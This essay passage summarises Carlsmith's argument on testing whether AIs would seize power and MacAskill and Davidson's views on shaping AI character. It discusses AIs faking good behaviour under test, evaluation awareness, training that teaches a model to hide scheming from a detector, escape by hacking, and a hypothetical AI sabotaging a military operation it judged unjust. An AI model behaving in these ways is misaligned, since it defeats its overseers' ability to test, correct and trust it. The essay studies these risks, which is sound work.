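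Carlsmith distinguishes gaining options from gaining ability. Most people would trust a kind and sincere friend even if the friend had the chance to kill them and take their money without being caught. If the friend first took a drug that greatly increased intelligence, they would find it harder to judge what the friend would do, because the friend might no longer be the person they knew. Carlsmith therefore recommends that developers increase an AI's abilities only while it has no dangerous options, and then study the more capable version thoroughly before giving it any.

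This would help with an AI that people deliberately put in charge. It would help less if greater ability itself created the dangerous options, for example by making the AI good enough at hacking to escape the computers its developers were testing it on.

Some worries about change matter less than they seem to. One is that an AI might take over, make itself vastly more intelligent and end up with unrecognizable values. As Carlsmith points out, the earlier, less capable AI would have to decide to start this process, so if it refused, the later one would never exist.

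### A choice that nobody can safely test

Giving an AI the power to take control is a dangerous way to learn what it would do with that power. Developers instead have to infer how it will behave when it could do catastrophic harm from how it behaves when it couldn't, and if they are wrong, they may not get to try again. Carlsmith calls this problem "generalization without room for mistakes."

People often make similar inferences. Carlsmith is confident that his best friend would not kill him given the chance, although the friend has never had one. Engineers landed people on the moon without first practicing there. A developer also needs to know only what an AI would do in the dangerous situations it will actually face, not in every imaginable one.

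His plan has four steps. First, developers get the AI to follow instructions wherever it is safe to test it. Second, they make sure that it isn't faking good behavior in those tests. Third, they learn how well its good behavior carries over to new situations. Fourth, they give it instructions that rule out seizing power. The second step is so important because, in the calculation above, *q* is 1 if an ill-disposed AI complies perfectly whenever it is safe to test it, and the tests are then worthless, however many there are.

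The third step is easiest when the new situation resembles the old ones. Carlsmith imagines an AI that has learned not to press a tempting button that would give it more computing power. Its developers have never tested it with fans of the Miami Dolphins, a football team. They could leave fans of three other teams out of its training, then check whether it still leaves the button alone with those fans. If it does, and isn't trying to mislead anyone, it will very probably behave the same way with Dolphins fans.

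The ability to take over the world may not closely resemble anything in the tests. Developers can study how an AI responds to a little more power, but people can still take that power back. The tests vary the AI's power while it remains under some supervision, but the important question is what happens when supervision no longer works.

One response is to convince the AI that it has a real chance to seize control when it doesn't. If that worked reliably, it would solve much of the problem. But an AI that is more capable than its testers may see through the deception, and evaluation awareness already makes this hard with current models. Carlsmith thinks directly changing an AI's internal picture of the world might make a false opportunity more convincing, but he doesn't think developers can count on it.

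Testing also becomes harder as AIs become more capable. An ordinary chat is safe with a weak model, but might not be with one that could talk almost anyone into anything. And if developers keep retraining a model until their detector no longer finds any scheming, they may end up with a model that hides its scheming better. Carlsmith thinks this is less likely if they use the detector only to check the results of training.

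Developers can at least study an AI far more closely than voters can study a candidate for president. Carlsmith thinks we may soon be able to trust an AI of roughly human ability more than we would trust a person to refuse world domination. But that is a low standard, because no sensible country would give a person that choice either.

### Who decides what character the AI has

If an AI's dispositions would matter so much, it makes sense to work on them before it has this power. MacAskill and Davidson think this is among the most valuable work anyone can do now. They point to moments when individual judgment had enormous consequences. In 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov received a satellite warning of an American missile attack. Protocol required him to report it, but he correctly judged it a false alarm and did not. In 1991, the leaders of a Soviet coup ordered special forces to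 storm the building where Boris Yeltsin and his allies were sheltering, and the commanders refused.

Both examples involve people who defied clear instructions, so neither situation was entirely weak. The examples show that character can matter even under pressure. They also show a benefit of involving many people, because another officer might have reported the warning. If copies of a single AI held all of those positions, they might all make the same choice, good or bad.

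MacAskill and Davidson don't claim that an AI should follow its conscience instead of its orders. In one of their scenarios, an AI with exemplary values sabotages a military operation it reasonably considers unjust, and the government replaces it with a model that simply does what it is told.

That scenario leads to what they consider the main argument against their view, which is that competition will force companies to build AIs that customers, voters and armies want, and that human instructions will determine what those AIs do. A company that trains an unusually principled AI may lose business to one that doesn't, and a user who dislikes an AI's advice can ignore it or find a way around its scruples. The character the developers chose would then make little difference.

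This objection is an argument from strong situations, but the two kinds of pressure act at different times. Competition affects which dispositions an AI gets, while instructions affect how far it can act on them. If nobody can check an AI's power, instructions do little to constrain it. Competition may already have shaped its dispositions by then, much as a struggle for power determines what kind of person becomes a dictator. The objection is therefore strong for an ordinary office assistant, but only the part about competition still applies to an AI with unprecedented power.

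MacAskill and Davidson reply that competition leaves companies plenty of room to choose how their AIs behave, since ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok already differ and still find customers. Some choices would also cost a company almost nothing in sales. For example, constitutional crises are rare, so customers have little reason to choose an AI by how it would behave in one. Early choices may also last, because the public will come to expect the behavior it gets used to, and each generation of AIs helps to build the next.

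They add that some traits may be easier to instill than others. A preference against AIs holding power could be a simpler target for training than a detailed picture of a good world. Having several safety traits could also protect people if one failed. If three traits each had a 20 percent chance of failing independently, all three would fail less than 1 percent of the time. Traits from the same training are unlikely to be that independent, since a single flaw in the training could weaken them all.

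The argument about rare events also has a weakness, because governments and armies will care how an AI would act in a coup once AIs can take part in one, even if customers do not. MacAskill and Davidson expect demands from governments and armies to arrive chaotically, and propose that companies and governments negotiate acceptable rules in advance and make it possible to verify that AIs follow them. Without such an agreement, a government that wanted an AI to obey it in every circumstance could demand that a company remove the rule that would stop the AI from helping the government seize power.
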